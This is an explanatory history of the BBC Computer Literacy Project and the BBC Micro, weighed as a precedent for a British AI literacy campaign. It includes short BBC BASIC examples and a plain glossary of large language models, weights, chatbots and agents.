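# The BBC Computer Literacy Project as a precedent for a national AI literacy campaign

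## What was the BBC Computer Literacy Project, and why is it recalled in talk of AI?

The BBC Computer Literacy Project was a British campaign to teach the public about computers. The BBC, the country's public broadcaster, began planning it in about 1980, launched it in January 1982 and ran it until 1989. It combined television series with a book, a programming course, an advice service and a home computer, the BBC Micro, which the Cambridge firm Acorn built to the BBC's specification. The organisers wanted ordinary adults to learn to control computers and not feel dominated by them. They worked in the BBC's adult education department, not in a school or ministry, although government departments supported the project and schools later made heavy use of what they produced.

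In December 2025 the British government proposed in a Green Paper, a consultation document, that the BBC help the public understand artificial intelligence (AI). Commentators soon recalled the Computer Literacy Project as a precedent.

### A film about lost jobs

The project's origins go back to 31 March 1978, when BBC 2 showed *Now the Chips are Down* (Goldwyn, 1978), a 79-minute edition of its science series *Horizon*. It was about the microprocessor, the working core of a computer on one small chip of silicon. A microprocessor cost less than £5 and could do what a giant computer had done a few years earlier. The programme showed a machine that read books aloud to a blind man, a driverless tractor, a Fiat production line in Italy and a warehouse that needed no staff. In its listing for the programme, the BBC predicted the loss of millions of jobs and asked why nobody was talking about it.

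Edward Goldwyn, who wrote and produced the film, had come to feel alone in his worry. In an interview for Connected Histories of the BBC's *Horizon at 50* (2014), he remembered civil servants on the staff of the minister Gerald Kaufman saying "Thank God you're doing this", because they could get nobody in government to pay attention. Kaufman's press officer then refused to let the minister see a rough cut. Soon afterwards, Goldwyn was cycling over Hammersmith Bridge when he saw the untroubled driver of a passing bus and thought of the film's ending. The narrator listed unanswered questions about work and wages and ended with "The silence is terrifying. It's time we talked about the future", and the screen went black. A studio debate followed.

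Tilly Blyth, a Science Museum curator who interviewed Goldwyn in 2006, writes in *Computing for the Masses* (2012) that the office of the Prime Minister, James Callaghan, asked for a copy of the programme that same night. One trade union made 78 copies for its members. It is less certain whether the whole cabinet watched it. *The Computer Literacy Project 1980*, the history page of a BBC online archive, describes the cabinet showing only as a rumour, but John Radcliffe, the project's executive producer, spoke of it as fact in a recorded conversation that the BBC (2018) published forty years later.

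Goldwyn's charge that the government had been "totally unaware" went too far. A minister told the Commons in December 1978 that Department of Employment officials had worked on microelectronics before that summer. But the visible effort came after the film. According to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, Callaghan announced in June that the Central Policy Review Staff, the cabinet's think tank, would lead work on the social and employment effects of the new technology, and by December his stated policy was that British industry should adopt microelectronics widely. He expected job losses on some production lines and in telecommunications to be offset by gains elsewhere. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the film, which aired when the country was already anxious about its economy after high inflation, rising unemployment and an emergency loan from the International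 Monetary Fund.

### The trip, the report and the first series

The film set off a long discussion in the BBC's Continuing Education Television department, which made programmes for adult learners. Its head, Sheila Innes, believed television could bring education to very large numbers of people. The department's advisory council and the BBC's education officers, who kept in touch with colleges and local authorities around the country, were also pressing for action. Innes asked two of the department's programme makers, David Allen and Robert Albury, to find out whether microelectronics deserved the BBC's attention. They travelled to the United States, France, Germany, Holland, Norway, Sweden and Japan. According to Blyth's *The legacy of BBC Micro*, the Manpower Services Commission, the public body that identified the country's training needs, funded the work with a £10,000 grant. The Commission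 had its own interest in the question because by December 1978, according to Hansard, it was taking part in a joint study of how microelectronics would affect employment over the next five to ten years.

Blyth dates the trip to early 1980, but the research abroad most probably took place in 1979. The television series that came out of the trip, the BBC's *The Silicon Factor*, began on 19 March 1980 and includes film of a 1979 mobile telephone trial in Chicago, as well as reports from Holland, Sweden and Norway. A trip in early 1980 would have left only about ten weeks to research, shoot and edit all that. Radcliffe also remembered the BBC holding consultative meetings with government departments in 1979.

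The resulting report, *Microelectronics*, ran to 64 pages. Allen and Albury set out the views of technologists, industrialists, trade unionists and educators, and argued that Britain would have to change its patterns of employment and its attitudes to work. They made a case for computing in schools and vocational training in further education colleges. They also wanted adult education for people in the professions, so that computer literacy would have advocates at every level of society. The BBC sent a copy to every Member of Parliament when the report was circulated to policymakers in August 1980. Two-Bit History, a blog on the history of computing, dates the report to 1979, and Blyth dates it to 1980. Both could be right if Allen and Albury finished a version for the Commission in 1979.

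*The Silicon Factor* had aired by then, in three programmes of about forty minutes between 19 March and 2 April 1980. Its presenter, the current affairs reporter Bernard Falk, played the layman. He taught an industrial robot to write his name, visited an Edinburgh psychiatric hospital where a machine had taken over labelling drugs, and asked whether British firms were falling behind foreign ones. The third programme dealt with the kinds of work that might disappear or grow. The series shared the *Horizon* film's concern about employment but spent more of its time on explanation, including a cartoon that used a driver's decisions at traffic lights to represent the steps of a computer program. Radcliffe later described a similar shift in the department's thinking, from how the technology affected people to how people used it.

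That second interest needed something more practical than documentaries. Two-Bit History dates the department's decision to make a ten-part series to late 1979, but in the BBC's account the staff were still discussing what to do around the beginning of 1980. If the earlier date is right, the report that MPs received in August 1980 helped to win support for an existing plan.

The department modelled the new campaign on the Adult Literacy Project, which it had run a few years earlier. In that project, the television series *On the Move*, with the actor Bob Hoskins, encouraged people to take reading courses, and two million did. The new campaign would also use television to arouse interest and leave most of the teaching to other services.

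### The parts, the people and the dates

In a notice of 16 June 1981, the BBC (1981) announced a ten-part television series, a book, and a microcomputer with a User Guide and a range of programs. The National Extension College, a distance-learning college in Cambridge, would offer a 30-hour course in BASIC, a programming language for beginners. A referral service would put viewers in touch with local sources of advice and help. Radio programmes came later, and the BBC also sent out software by teletext, the text service it broadcast alongside its television pictures. The government's Microelectronics Education Programme, which paid for teacher training and classroom software, ran at the same time but was a separate scheme.

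Radcliffe, as executive producer, had to persuade a doubtful BBC management, and Blyth credits him with much of the project's success. Allen became project editor. Paul Kriwaczek produced the opening series, *The Computer Programme*, in which Chris Serle played the beginner and Ian McNaught-Davis, who had programmed large business computers, played the expert. John Coll, a former physics teacher, advised on programming and wrote the outline of the computer with Allen. David Kitson, a BBC engineer, oversaw its design and manufacture. Roberts Salkeld led the education officers. The project's most visible supporter in government was Kenneth Baker, minister for information technology under Margaret Thatcher, whose Conservatives had replaced Callaghan's Labour government in May 1979.

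Much of the surviving story comes from these same people. Radcliffe wrote the first history, the BBC's *Towards Computer Literacy* (1983), and Allen helped to create the online archive on which most later accounts draw. Memories recorded thirty or forty years later have blurred some of the dates, including the launch date. The BBC's history page dates the launch to March 1982, but the BBC's *Computer Literacy Project Timeline*, a page of the same archive, dates it to January 1982.

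The notice of June 1981 clears up most of the confusion over the opening date. The BBC then planned to show the series first on BBC 1 on Sunday 10 January 1982, repeat it for schools and colleges on BBC 2 the next afternoon, and run it late at night on BBC 1 from 22 March. *Project Series*, the BBC's list of all the programmes, gives 11 January as the first broadcast. The credits in *The Computer Book* by Bradbeer, De Bono and Laurie, which accompanied the series, also give BBC 2 and January. The project therefore opened on 11 January 1982, and the March date probably comes from the late-night run, which drew the largest audiences. Radcliffe remembered moving the series from September 1981 to give Acorn time to finish the computer. The BBC must have decided this by the middle of 1981, because the June notice already gave the January date.

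The table below follows the archive's list for the programmes and, for the computer, a talk by Allen in the BBC's collection.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March 1978 | *Horizon* film "Now the Chips are Down" |
| 1979 | Meetings with government departments; research abroad (probable date) |
| 19 March 1980 | First programme of *The Silicon Factor* |
| August 1980 | *Microelectronics* goes to MPs |
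| December 1980 | Specification for the computer |
| March 1981 | Acorn wins the contract |
| 17 May 1981 | *Managing the Micro*, on computers in small businesses, begins |
| 11 January 1982 | *The Computer Programme* begins: launch of the project |
| 10 January 1983 | *Making the Most of the Micro* begins |
| 2 October 1983 | First live special, with questions and comments from viewers |
| 5 October 1984 | *Micro Live*, a regular magazine programme, begins |
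| 25 April 1985 | *The Learning Machine*, a sceptical series on computers in education, begins |
| 30 August 1985 | *With a Little Help from the Chip*, on disability, begins |
| 24 October 1988 | *Electric Avenue*, the last new series, begins |
| 1989 | The project ends |

The archive lists 146 programmes. Nearly a third are episodes of *Micro Live*, which ran for three years. The last programme is *The Trojan Mouse*, a retrospective that the BBC broadcast in April 1992.

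### The vocabulary of AI

The AI most people now encounter is a large language model, a program that produces text using patterns learned from an enormous quantity of writing. Engineers start with a program that predicts at random. They feed it passages of text, have it predict the next word or part of a word, and compare the prediction with the actual text. After each round, a training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the program to make the correct continuation a little more probable. Over trillions of words the predictions become very good, which requires the program to absorb a great deal about grammar, facts and how people argue. Developers then train it further, on examples and ratings of good answers, until it responds to questions and instructions instead of merely continuing text.

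Those adjustable numbers are the model's weights. A large model has many billions of them, sometimes more than a trillion. Programmers don't choose them one by one, and the file that stores them contains nothing resembling an instruction. A viewer who typed in ten lines of BASIC in 1982 could point to the line that turned the screen red, but a model's weights contain no such line.

When someone types a request, or prompt, the model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This randomness is one reason the same question can get different answers. Because the calculation is based on which text is probable, a fluent and confident sentence may be false.

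A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model that people use through a chat window. The company that runs it usually adds standing instructions that the user does not see, and can replace the model from one day to the next.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering. Software around the model gives it tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or access to the files on a computer. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce its next step. An agent asked to arrange a meeting may read the calendar, write to four colleagues and book a room. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has checked it, for example in an email it has already sent, while a chatbot's mistake takes effect only if a person acts on it.

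Access to an AI model's weights matters to anyone who wants the model to stay the same. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers, so users can reach the model only over the internet and on the company's terms. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anybody with a powerful enough computer can download them, run the model at home or in a classroom, and still have the identical copy five years later.

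AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a person needs to use, judge and make decisions about AI systems. Some educators mean mainly the ability to get useful work out of a chatbot, while others stress understanding how the systems work and where they fail, or judging when not to use them. User control is narrower and more practical. It is a person's power to direct an AI system, predict and check what it does, limit it, and stop or refuse it. This differs from the technical work developers do to oversee their own models. Someone can write excellent prompts and still have very little control over an agent that has their email password.

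## What did controlling a computer mean, and why did it need one machine?

The best-known statement of the project's aim is that people should learn to "use and control computers not feel dominated by them". This wording comes from the history page of the BBC's online archive, which opened in 2018, almost thirty years after the project ended. Two-Bit History later quoted it when describing what the department decided in late 1979, so readers could easily mistake it for wording from 1979. The other famous version is Allen's "We didn't want people to be controlled by it, but to control it", which Blyth traces to a panel discussion in Cambridge on 25 March 2012, for the machine's thirtieth anniversary. In an interview for the archive by the BBC (2018), Innes said that a powerful technology must not dominate us, and thought AI raised the same issue. Allen had worked for Innes and helped to make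 the archive, so these witnesses are not independent of each other.

In its notice of 16 June 1981, the BBC said more plainly that it wanted to introduce interested adults to computing and let viewers "learn through direct experience how to program and use a microcomputer", with no mention of domination. Two years later, looking back in *Towards Computer Literacy*, Radcliffe wrote of "some genuine understanding of this new subject", which he thought might matter almost as much as reading and writing. Blyth quotes a statement that gives the project a broader purpose, to make people more aware of computers and of their possible uses at home, at work and at school. But she found the statement in a file about the launch of the BBC Master, a successor to the BBC Micro that Acorn brought out in 1986.

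The May 1981 listing for the BBC's *Managing the Micro*, a series on computers in business that Allen produced, mentioned "software control" as the supposed key to the microprocessor's importance. This meant control of a machine by a program. A factory could give a robot arm a new job by changing its instructions, without rebuilding it. Allen's later phrase is closely related, because whoever writes the instructions controls the machine. Kriwaczek had made a similar point to his superiors. According to the historian Jimmy Maher's *The BBC Micro* (2012), he asked whether the BBC had a duty to "put some of the power of computing into the public's hands" instead of only making programmes about it. He then got to make a series with the working title *Hands-On Micros*.

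So the idea was probably there from the start, and the slogan looks like a later refinement. People can become aware of computers without using one, but they need a computer to learn to control it. That need led the BBC into the computer business.

### Why programming, and why BASIC

Television was meant to arouse interest, and most of the learning would happen elsewhere. According to Blyth, Radcliffe's team thought people had to learn about computers by using them, first running a program, then adapting it, then writing their own.

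In 1980 the gap between using a computer and programming one was small, whereas now nearly everybody uses a computer and few people program one. A typical home computer started up with a prompt on an otherwise blank screen and did nothing until its owner typed a command, usually in BASIC. Shops sold few programs, and magazines printed many more as listings for readers to type in. Even loading a program from a cassette required typing a few words of BASIC.

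Two mathematicians at Dartmouth College in the United States designed BASIC (Beginners' All-purpose Symbolic Instruction Code) in 1964 for students who were not scientists. It uses a small vocabulary of English words, and the computer runs a program line by line, so a beginner sees at once whether each line works. The team considered the alternatives too hard. Machine code, the numeric instructions that a microprocessor runs directly, is laborious even for experts, and Pascal, a language popular in universities, required more discipline than a beginner was likely to have.

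There was no single BASIC. In the United States, most manufacturers bought theirs from Microsoft, so programs could move between machines with some adjustment. Maher describes the British market as more confused. Nascom used Microsoft's version, but Acorn and Sinclair Research had each written their own, and both were idiosyncratic. Even small differences could ruin a lesson. Sinclair's machines required the word LET before an instruction such as A=5, while most others made it optional. If a presenter typed a program on screen for one make, viewers with another could get an error message.

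The BBC therefore first planned a language rather than a machine, and called it ABC, Adopted BASIC for Computers. John Coll, who represented a teachers' group called Micro Users in Secondary Education, pressed for a "structured" version that beginners could follow but that would also suit long, intricate programs. The Department of Industry helped the BBC gather the manufacturers in Cavendish Square in London, where the BBC offered them a place in the project if they all put ABC on their computers.

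The manufacturers would not adopt ABC, the proposed common dialect of BASIC, unless somebody else paid. A home computer stored its BASIC in read-only memory (ROM), a chip whose contents could not be changed after manufacture, so a new dialect meant developing a new chip. Each firm would have paid for a change that partly benefited its rivals' customers. A summary of Allen's lecture in *The Backstory* (Allen, 2013) gives the manufacturers' answer as "On your bike", but Radcliffe, in a recollection recorded by the BBC in 2018, said they would have accepted ABC if the department had met the cost. Neither the department nor the BBC would pay. If Radcliffe's account is right, public money might have produced a common language across many makes, without a BBC computer. The BBC's timeline lists a "futile search for compatibility across machines" just before the decision to have a machine of its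 own.

### Newbury, the specification and the tender

The BBC turned first to Newbury Laboratories, which was developing a computer called the NewBrain. The government had a stake in the firm through the National Enterprise Board, a state body that held shares in struggling or promising companies. Blyth says the BBC chose Newbury to avoid a tie to a big commercial manufacturer. Maher writes that the BBC drew up requirements that matched the NewBrain exactly and advertised them so quietly that no other firm noticed. In his view, officials hoped that a BBC endorsement would rescue a bad public investment.

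Maher infers the motive from that coincidence, and a publicly owned firm could have appealed for either reason. But according to the book chapter *Sinclair Research and the BBC*, Chris Curry, one of Acorn's two founders, questioned the choice of Newbury at the time because it seemed to rest largely on one government department's recommendation. The BBC had discussed Newbury's NewBrain for about two years without seeing a prototype, and by the end of 1980 it had given up on the machine.

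Between Christmas 1980 and New Year, Coll and Allen wrote a functional description of the computer they wanted. It had to survive both a television studio and ordinary use. They wanted it to be "transparent", so that people could work out what a computer was doing through real examples, and as much fun for beginners to program as for experts. Many of the details followed from where people would use it. The machine needed outputs for domestic televisions and studio equipment, text sharp enough for word processing, a network connection, a cassette interface for saving programs, colour, sound, and inputs that could take readings in a school science lesson. It also had to receive telesoftware, programs sent as part of the television signal. Someone on the project later described the specification as having "everything but the kitchen sink in it", and the price still had to be low enough for a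 large audience.

Two of the requirements were in tension. The machine had to be expandable so that it could work with future hardware, but it also had to run as much existing software as possible. Much business software then ran on an operating system called CP/M, which needed a Z80 microprocessor or a relative of it. According to *Acorn Advert*, a computing history page based on a September 1981 advertisement, the BBC originally required a Z80 but dropped that requirement when it revised the specification after the NewBrain's failure. Acorn used a different chip, the 6502. Compatibility became an optional extra, and the June 1981 notice offers a second processor with a Z80 for £399, more than the computer itself, which cost £235 or £335 depending on the model.

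The BBC then approached seven British firms: Acorn, Nascom, Newbury, Research Machines, Sinclair Research, Tangerine and Transam. It avoided an open competition because it expected too many bids, some from firms with no track record and some from Japanese and American companies that might beat the British ones. Six replied. After a round of meetings, the BBC gave the leading contenders less than a week to build a prototype that met part of the specification.

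Acorn had sold about 10,000 of its earlier computer, the Atom, and already had plans for a new one, the Proton, but it had no working prototype. Its engineers, among them Steve Furber and Sophie Wilson, worked for three days and two nights to build one. They brought in Ram Banerjee, whom Wilson remembered as "the fastest gun in the West", to make the connections by wrapping wires around pins, a quick way of building a trial circuit. He finished on the Wednesday, but on Thursday night the machine still did not work. Hermann Hauser, Acorn's other founder, suggested cutting the cable that joined the prototype to the equipment the engineers were using to develop it. Furber thought the idea "completely daft", but they had no others, and cutting the cable worked. The computer was running by seven on Friday morning. When the BBC's visitors arrived at ten, BASIC was working, and by the afternoon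 graphics were too.

Accounts differ on how much the demonstration mattered. Hauser thought the contract had not depended on it. Radcliffe remembered it as impressive and a strong influence on the decision, and the BBC's staff could see that Acorn had got further in a week than Newbury had in two years. Acorn was also willing to please. One of its team told Blyth, "We were doing just what the BBC wanted us to do", and contrasted Acorn with Clive Sinclair, the head of Sinclair Research.

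Maher dates Acorn's frantic week to December 1980, but early 1981 is more likely, because the specification was written after Christmas and meetings with six firms followed. Sources also differ on the date of the contract. Allen gives March 1981, and Popular Computing Weekly's *Acorn Contract Shoot-out* (1983) gives April. March fits better with Hartnell (1982), who recalled in *ZX Spectrum 48K* that Sinclair was publicly angry about the result in March 1981. April may be when the contract was signed.

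Acorn and the BBC still had to agree on a programming language. Richard Russell, a BBC engineer who helped to specify it, describes the choice in *A History of BBC BASIC*. The BBC could have insisted on standard Microsoft BASIC but thought it discouraged good habits. Acorn was writing a better language for its next machine, but it was too different from everyone else's. The compromise was BBC BASIC, which Wilson wrote. Programs written for Microsoft's version would need little or no alteration, and people who wanted the newer features could use them.

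The resulting language was close to ABC but not identical to it. In the summary of his 2018 interview, Radcliffe calls it only "a good BASIC". The June 1981 notice lists WHILE...ENDWHILE, which repeats instructions for as long as a condition holds, but Acorn left it out of the BBC Micro and added it only on a later computer, the Archimedes. However, the technical specification that the BBC (1981) issued in April promised an assembler inside BASIC. With it, an owner could write instructions for the microprocessor itself in the middle of a BASIC program.

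### Sinclair's objection

Clive Sinclair had made the home computer affordable in Britain with the ZX80, which cost less than £100. When he learnt that the BBC planned another version of BASIC, he wrote to say that this would be a serious mistake. He argued that people who followed the programmes would be able to use only the BBC's computer, which might not suit them. He had a commercial interest, since he wanted a meeting to present his firm as the natural manufacturer. He also had his own dialect of BASIC. Like the BBC, Sinclair Research had rejected Microsoft BASIC because it lacked features the firm thought necessary.

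The BBC seems to have given Sinclair the same chance as Curry, though Maher says it did not. Blyth lists Sinclair Research among the seven firms the BBC approached, and in 1983 an Acorn spokesman told Popular Computing Weekly that Sinclair had "tendered for the original contract and lost". Blyth says Sinclair refused to adapt his programming language or redesign the machine he had ready, but Sinclair told the press that he had offered a computer within the BBC's specification. The BBC doubted this, and its staff feared a BBC-branded Sinclair machine with too little memory and too little room to expand.

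After losing the BBC contract, Sinclair accused the BBC of "damaging the whole progress of computers in this country" in an August 1981 interview with *Your Computer*, quoted in Maher's *The Speccy* (2012). He complained that the BBC's BASIC lacked features such as single-key entry, in which one key produced a whole command word. Kriwaczek called Sinclair's products "throwaway". When Sinclair launched his next computer, the ZX Spectrum, in April 1982, he joked that the firm had considered calling it "Not the BBC Micro".

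A better reply than Kriwaczek's is that the BBC first offered every manufacturer a shared standard, which they turned down, and then kept its own programming language close to the most common one. Russell remembers that it did this to avoid disenfranchising people who already owned other machines. The June 1981 notice expresses the hope that simple programs would move between the BBC Micro and similar machines "with comparatively little modification".

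Even so, Sinclair had a point about the viewers of 1982. His computers far outsold the BBC's, so many people who learnt at home learnt a dialect that the programmes did not use. BBC BASIC became available on other computers only later. Russell wrote a version for Z80 computers, which went on sale in 1983, and by 1986 BBC BASIC ran on machines from Research Machines, Tatung and Amstrad and on the IBM PC. In 1988 Sinclair brought out a notebook computer, the Z88, with Russell's BBC BASIC built in.

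Skills carried over between machines better than programs did. One of Maher's readers, who had learnt on a Spectrum by typing in games from magazines, recalled that at school he "just had to adapt to the different BASIC". One enthusiast's memory does not prove much about ordinary learners, but it suggests that Sinclair's argument left out how much a person who has understood a loop in one dialect already has of what they need for another. The difficulty comes earlier, when learners can't yet tell whether a surprising result is their own mistake or a peculiarity of the machine.

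### Three lines of BBC BASIC

A very small program shows this. An owner of a BBC Micro types these lines:

```
10 FOR N=1 TO 5
20 PRINT N*N
30 NEXT N
```

N is a variable, a named place where the computer keeps a number, and the asterisk means "multiplied by". Line 10 puts 1 into N and sets 5 as the limit. Line 20 prints N times N. Line 30 adds 1 to N and, if the result is not above the limit, sends the computer back to line 20. The learner can work out on paper that the program will print 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, each on its own line, then type RUN and see the same result.

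Now suppose the learner wants the squares in descending order, and reasons that the loop should go from 5 to 1. They type a new line 10, which replaces the old one because it has the same number:

```
10 FOR N=5 TO 1
```

The obvious prediction is 25, 16, 9, 4, 1. The computer prints 25 and stops.

The explanation is in the three lines. Line 10 puts 5 into N, and line 20 prints 25. Line 30 adds 1, as it always does unless the program specifies otherwise, which makes 6. The limit is 1, so 6 is too big and the loop ends. The learner had imagined that the computer would notice the direction from the two numbers, but it only adds and compares. The repair is to state the step:

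```
10 FOR N=5 TO 1 STEP -1
```

This prints the squares from 25 down to 1. The learner has given an instruction, predicted the result, seen the prediction fail, found the false belief behind it and corrected the instruction. In practice, controlling a computer meant working through this cycle, which took perhaps two minutes.

On a ZX Spectrum, the faulty version prints nothing. Sinclair's BASIC compares N with the limit before the first pass through the loop, while BBC BASIC compares them only at the end of each pass. Neither is wrong, but the difference is the practical case for using one dialect. If a presenter had explained the single 25 on television, Spectrum owners would not have seen it on their own screens, and a beginner would have had no way of knowing why.

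Other features of the machine supported the same cycle. A learner who typed M instead of N in line 20 got the message "No such variable at line 20". If a mistake made the program run for ever, the Escape key stopped it. Typing LIST brought the whole program back to the screen.

### What made control teachable

Five properties of the machine did most of the work in that exercise.

| Property | What it allowed a learner to do | What provided it |
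|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | Compare the screen at home with the book, the course and the presenter's screen | One dialect in every part of the project |
| Unchanging | Rely next year on a rule learnt today | BASIC in a read-only chip |
| Documented | Look up the rule after a wrong prediction | A User Guide in the box, with a software specification and a guide to programming |
| Inspectable | Read every instruction in the program and find the one that caused the result | Programs in plain BASIC, which LIST displayed |
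| Owned by the user | Alter, break and restart anything without permission | Outright purchase, with programs on cassettes at home |

The cheaper model of the BBC Micro had half the memory of the other, so some programs ran only on the more expensive one. Acorn revised BBC BASIC in 1982, adding two commands and fixing bugs, but computers already sold kept the old version until their owners changed the chip. No company could alter them remotely overnight, as companies now do with chatbots.

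Users could also inspect only some of the software. LIST displayed a user's program but not the program, stored in a chip, that interpreted it, and many commercial games were in machine code that few owners could read. The programs users could read were enough for learning. Visitors to the BBC's *Browse The Computer Literacy Project Archive* can still run 166 programs from the broadcasts on an emulator, software that imitates the old machine, and can list and change them as viewers did.

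Only one of the five, sameness, depended on the BBC. A Spectrum was just as unchanging as a BBC Micro, and its owner had a manual, could list programs and could do what they liked with it. Any home computer of 1982 could have been used to teach the people who owned that make. The BBC needed a machine so that learners would all have the same one and a single broadcast could teach everybody at once. If the manufacturers had accepted ABC, the BBC would have had most of that sameness without a machine.

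The BBC also wanted the machine to be well built. Russell's 1981 hardware specification, *The BBC Microcomputer System*, calls for "the highest engineering standards", and a teacher can build a lesson on a machine only if it behaves the same way in class as it did in rehearsal. Reliability cost money, however. Maher reports that the BBC had hoped for a computer under £200, and the price passed that before the first one left the factory.

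### Was programming the same thing as literacy?

Many computer scientists thought BASIC was a poor way to learn programming, let alone literacy. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1975 that students who had met BASIC first were, as potential programmers, "mentally mutilated beyond hope of regeneration". He was exaggerating for effect, but there was a serious complaint underneath. Early versions of BASIC relied on GOTO, an instruction to jump to a numbered line. The squares program looks like this when written with it:

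```
10 N=1
20 PRINT N*N
30 N=N+1
40 IF N<6 THEN GOTO 20
```

Readers learn only at line 40 that line 20 will run five times, and then they have to go back. This is no trouble in a four-line program, but in one of four hundred lines, with dozens of jumps crossing one another, even the author can lose track of which line runs when. The owner of such a program can see every line and still not control it, so the complaint bore directly on the project's aim.

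Coll's structured BASIC was an answer to this. BBC BASIC kept GOTO, but it also let people collect instructions under a name of their own choosing:

```
10 PROCsquares(5)
20 END
30 DEF PROCsquares(L)
40 LOCAL N
50 FOR N=1 TO L
60 PRINT N*N
70 NEXT N
80 ENDPROC
```

Line 10 is now nearly readable as English. A beginner could copy the last six lines from a book, use the new command and learn how it works later. The word LOCAL keeps the procedure's N separate from any other N in the program, so changing one does not cause a puzzling fault elsewhere. Some versions of Microsoft's BASIC at the time recognised only the first few letters of a variable's name, while BBC BASIC allowed long, descriptive names. Coll argued that the language could be easy at the start without teaching habits that learners would have to drop. His argument was good, but BBC BASIC did not force anyone to write well, and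 it runs the four-line version above perfectly.

Better BASIC did not address the broader criticism that programming is only one part of what a person needs to know about computers. Some of these critics worked on the project. Radcliffe wrote in 1983 that early ideas in Britain and America had treated programming as the main route to computer literacy, and that his team had moved away from this. They still valued hands-on experience but put "less emphasis on programming and more on wider understanding". They wanted people to try ready-made programs for everyday tasks and to see how a home computer related to the large machines that ran industry and commerce. Radcliffe recalled a debate between a group that wanted the first series to give practical advice on using a micro and a group that wanted it to explain principles, which prevailed.

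The education officers thought similarly. Blyth found a paper that Salkeld tabled in April 1982, three months after the launch, which compared the public's fascination with the computer itself to the early days of radio, when enthusiasts cared more about their sets than about the broadcasts. The paper predicted that people would soon become more interested in the content and the uses. Blyth also cites the sociologist Leslie Haddon, who found that many home computer users of the early 1980s were inventing purposes for a machine that did very little. Programming often became an end in itself, and owners could control the computer without having anything in particular to do with it.

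Some hobbyists made the opposite complaint, that the series taught too little BASIC, though Maher thinks television was a hopeless medium for teaching it. Two-Bit History sides with Radcliffe, comparing the series with today's online coding lessons. It argues that a learner can memorise a programming language's punctuation and still see the computer as a magical box, while someone who understands that it only follows simple steps no longer does, even if they never write a program. This argument is persuasive about confidence but less so about control, because a person can understand that a computer follows instructions and still be unable to change any of them.

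The exercise with the squares suggests a narrower defence of programming, that it was useful more for the habit of predicting, checking and finding the cause of an error than for the programs people wrote, most of which were trivial. Ready-made software could teach some of that habit too. The packages the BBC planned in 1981 included a home database, a simple design program, and scientific and business simulations, and a user of any of them could change an entry and see what followed. But when an error in the program made the result wrong, only somebody who could read the program could find the cause.

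Learning to program did not address the fear that had prompted the project. The workers in the *Horizon* film were at risk from computers that belonged to their employers. A warehouseman who learnt to write a loop could control his home computer but still had no say in whether the warehouse was automated. If "dominated" referred to this lack of say, people needed to know who used computers, for what purposes and with what effects, so that they could argue about it as employees and voters. That is closer to the aim of awareness than to that of control, which may be why the BBC never chose between them. The first programme of the BBC's *The Computer Programme* opened with "What can computers do for us?" and followed this with questions about who was using them and where the technology was likely to lead.

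## How did the programmes, courses and advice service work together?

The BBC took its plan from the Adult Literacy Project. In a lecture that the BBC has summarised, Allen described the broadcasts as the stimulus and hands-on support as the follow-up. People who struggle to read are unlikely to answer a printed advertisement for reading lessons, but they could watch *On the Move*, and a network around the country could then find them a course. Unlike people learning to read, computing learners needed a machine costing several hundred pounds, so somebody had to find them a computer to practise on as well as a teacher.

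An imagined viewer, Joan, can show how the parts fitted together. She is fifty-three and keeps the accounts for a builders' merchant in Leeds. Her employer has started talking about buying a computer, and she has never used one. She misses the daytime showings of *The Computer Programme* and first sees it on Monday 22 March 1982, when a late-night run begins on BBC 1 at 11.20 pm.

### What Joan saw

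The producers had people like Joan in mind. Two-Bit History (2019) quotes Radcliffe explaining that they avoided "impressively competent youngsters", who were likely to make older viewers more anxious. In the first programme the reporter, Gill Nevill, visited Phyllis Arandale, who looked about sixty and did the accounts of her small sweet shop on a Commodore PET. Arandale had started doing computer work for other businesses, and said she would not mind if this work replaced the shop. After this film, the presenters loaded a bat-and-ball game into a BBC Micro from a cassette, and the programme showed an airline booking made through Prestel, British Telecom's information service.

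The third programme, *Talking to a Machine*, shows the method best. Chris Serle opened by saying that programming means talking to a machine in a particular language. The programme then spent three and a half of its twenty-four minutes on a fairground organ. Metal prongs in the organ pass through holes in a folded strip of card, and the holes determine which notes sound. The card is a program, but the organ can only play music. The programme next showed an early Ferranti computer, programmed with plugs and sockets. It had once controlled an ammonia plant and now played a tune, so viewers saw that one computer could do two unrelated jobs.

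Ian McNaught-Davis then explained what a computer does when it seems idle. It keeps running a loop that checks whether anybody has pressed a key, and he compared this to the changing of the guard. To explain a subroutine, a group of instructions that a program uses repeatedly, he and Serle laid the organ's card out on the studio floor and found the stretches where the refrain returned. He said somebody could cut out the repeats and add an instruction to go back to the first refrain. A procedure such as PROCsquares in BBC BASIC works on the same principle.

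After a short comparison of programming languages, including an admission that BASIC made mistakes easier to make, Nevill visited a computer-controlled lathe that was cutting a complicated part. The longest item, at six minutes, was back in the studio, where Serle and McNaught-Davis used BASIC on a BBC Micro to control a small industrial robot arm. The arm fed fish in a tank as the credits rolled.

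About a quarter of the programme was practical BASIC, and the producers put it straight after a film of a machine doing similar work in industry. The 1978 *Horizon* film had shown robots as a threat to jobs, while this programme showed a beginner helping to program one. Joan could not repeat the demonstration at home, and she would have learned several good ideas but no practical skill.

*The Computer Book* was the easiest next step. Bradbeer and colleagues told readers they needed no computer and that the book was not a programming course. They compared computing in 1982 with engineering in the railway age, when well-educated people believed that travelling faster than 30 miles an hour would kill them. Later generations absorbed enough physics from everyday life to know better, and the book aimed to give readers the same rough sense of what was practical and what was absurd in computing.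 It also had a glossary, and the authors expected people to dip into it.

### A letter to the referral service

Joan next writes to or phones the Computer Referral Service. Broadcasting Support Services, which handled follow-up to programmes, ran the service under an agreement with the BBC, with money from the National Extension College, Acorn and the Department of Industry. Sister organisations covered Scotland and Northern Ireland.

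The advice service depended on a register. Broadcasting Support Services invited any organisation that could help beginners to sign up, and according to Blyth 800 adult centres, universities and computer clubs did so within a month. The total later passed 1,000. Staff kept the register on a computer so that they could send each enquirer details of what was available nearby. They could suggest an introductory course, a club or, for people not yet ready for a class, a person or workshop offering informal advice. They could also direct businesses to suitable college courses and impartial consultants.

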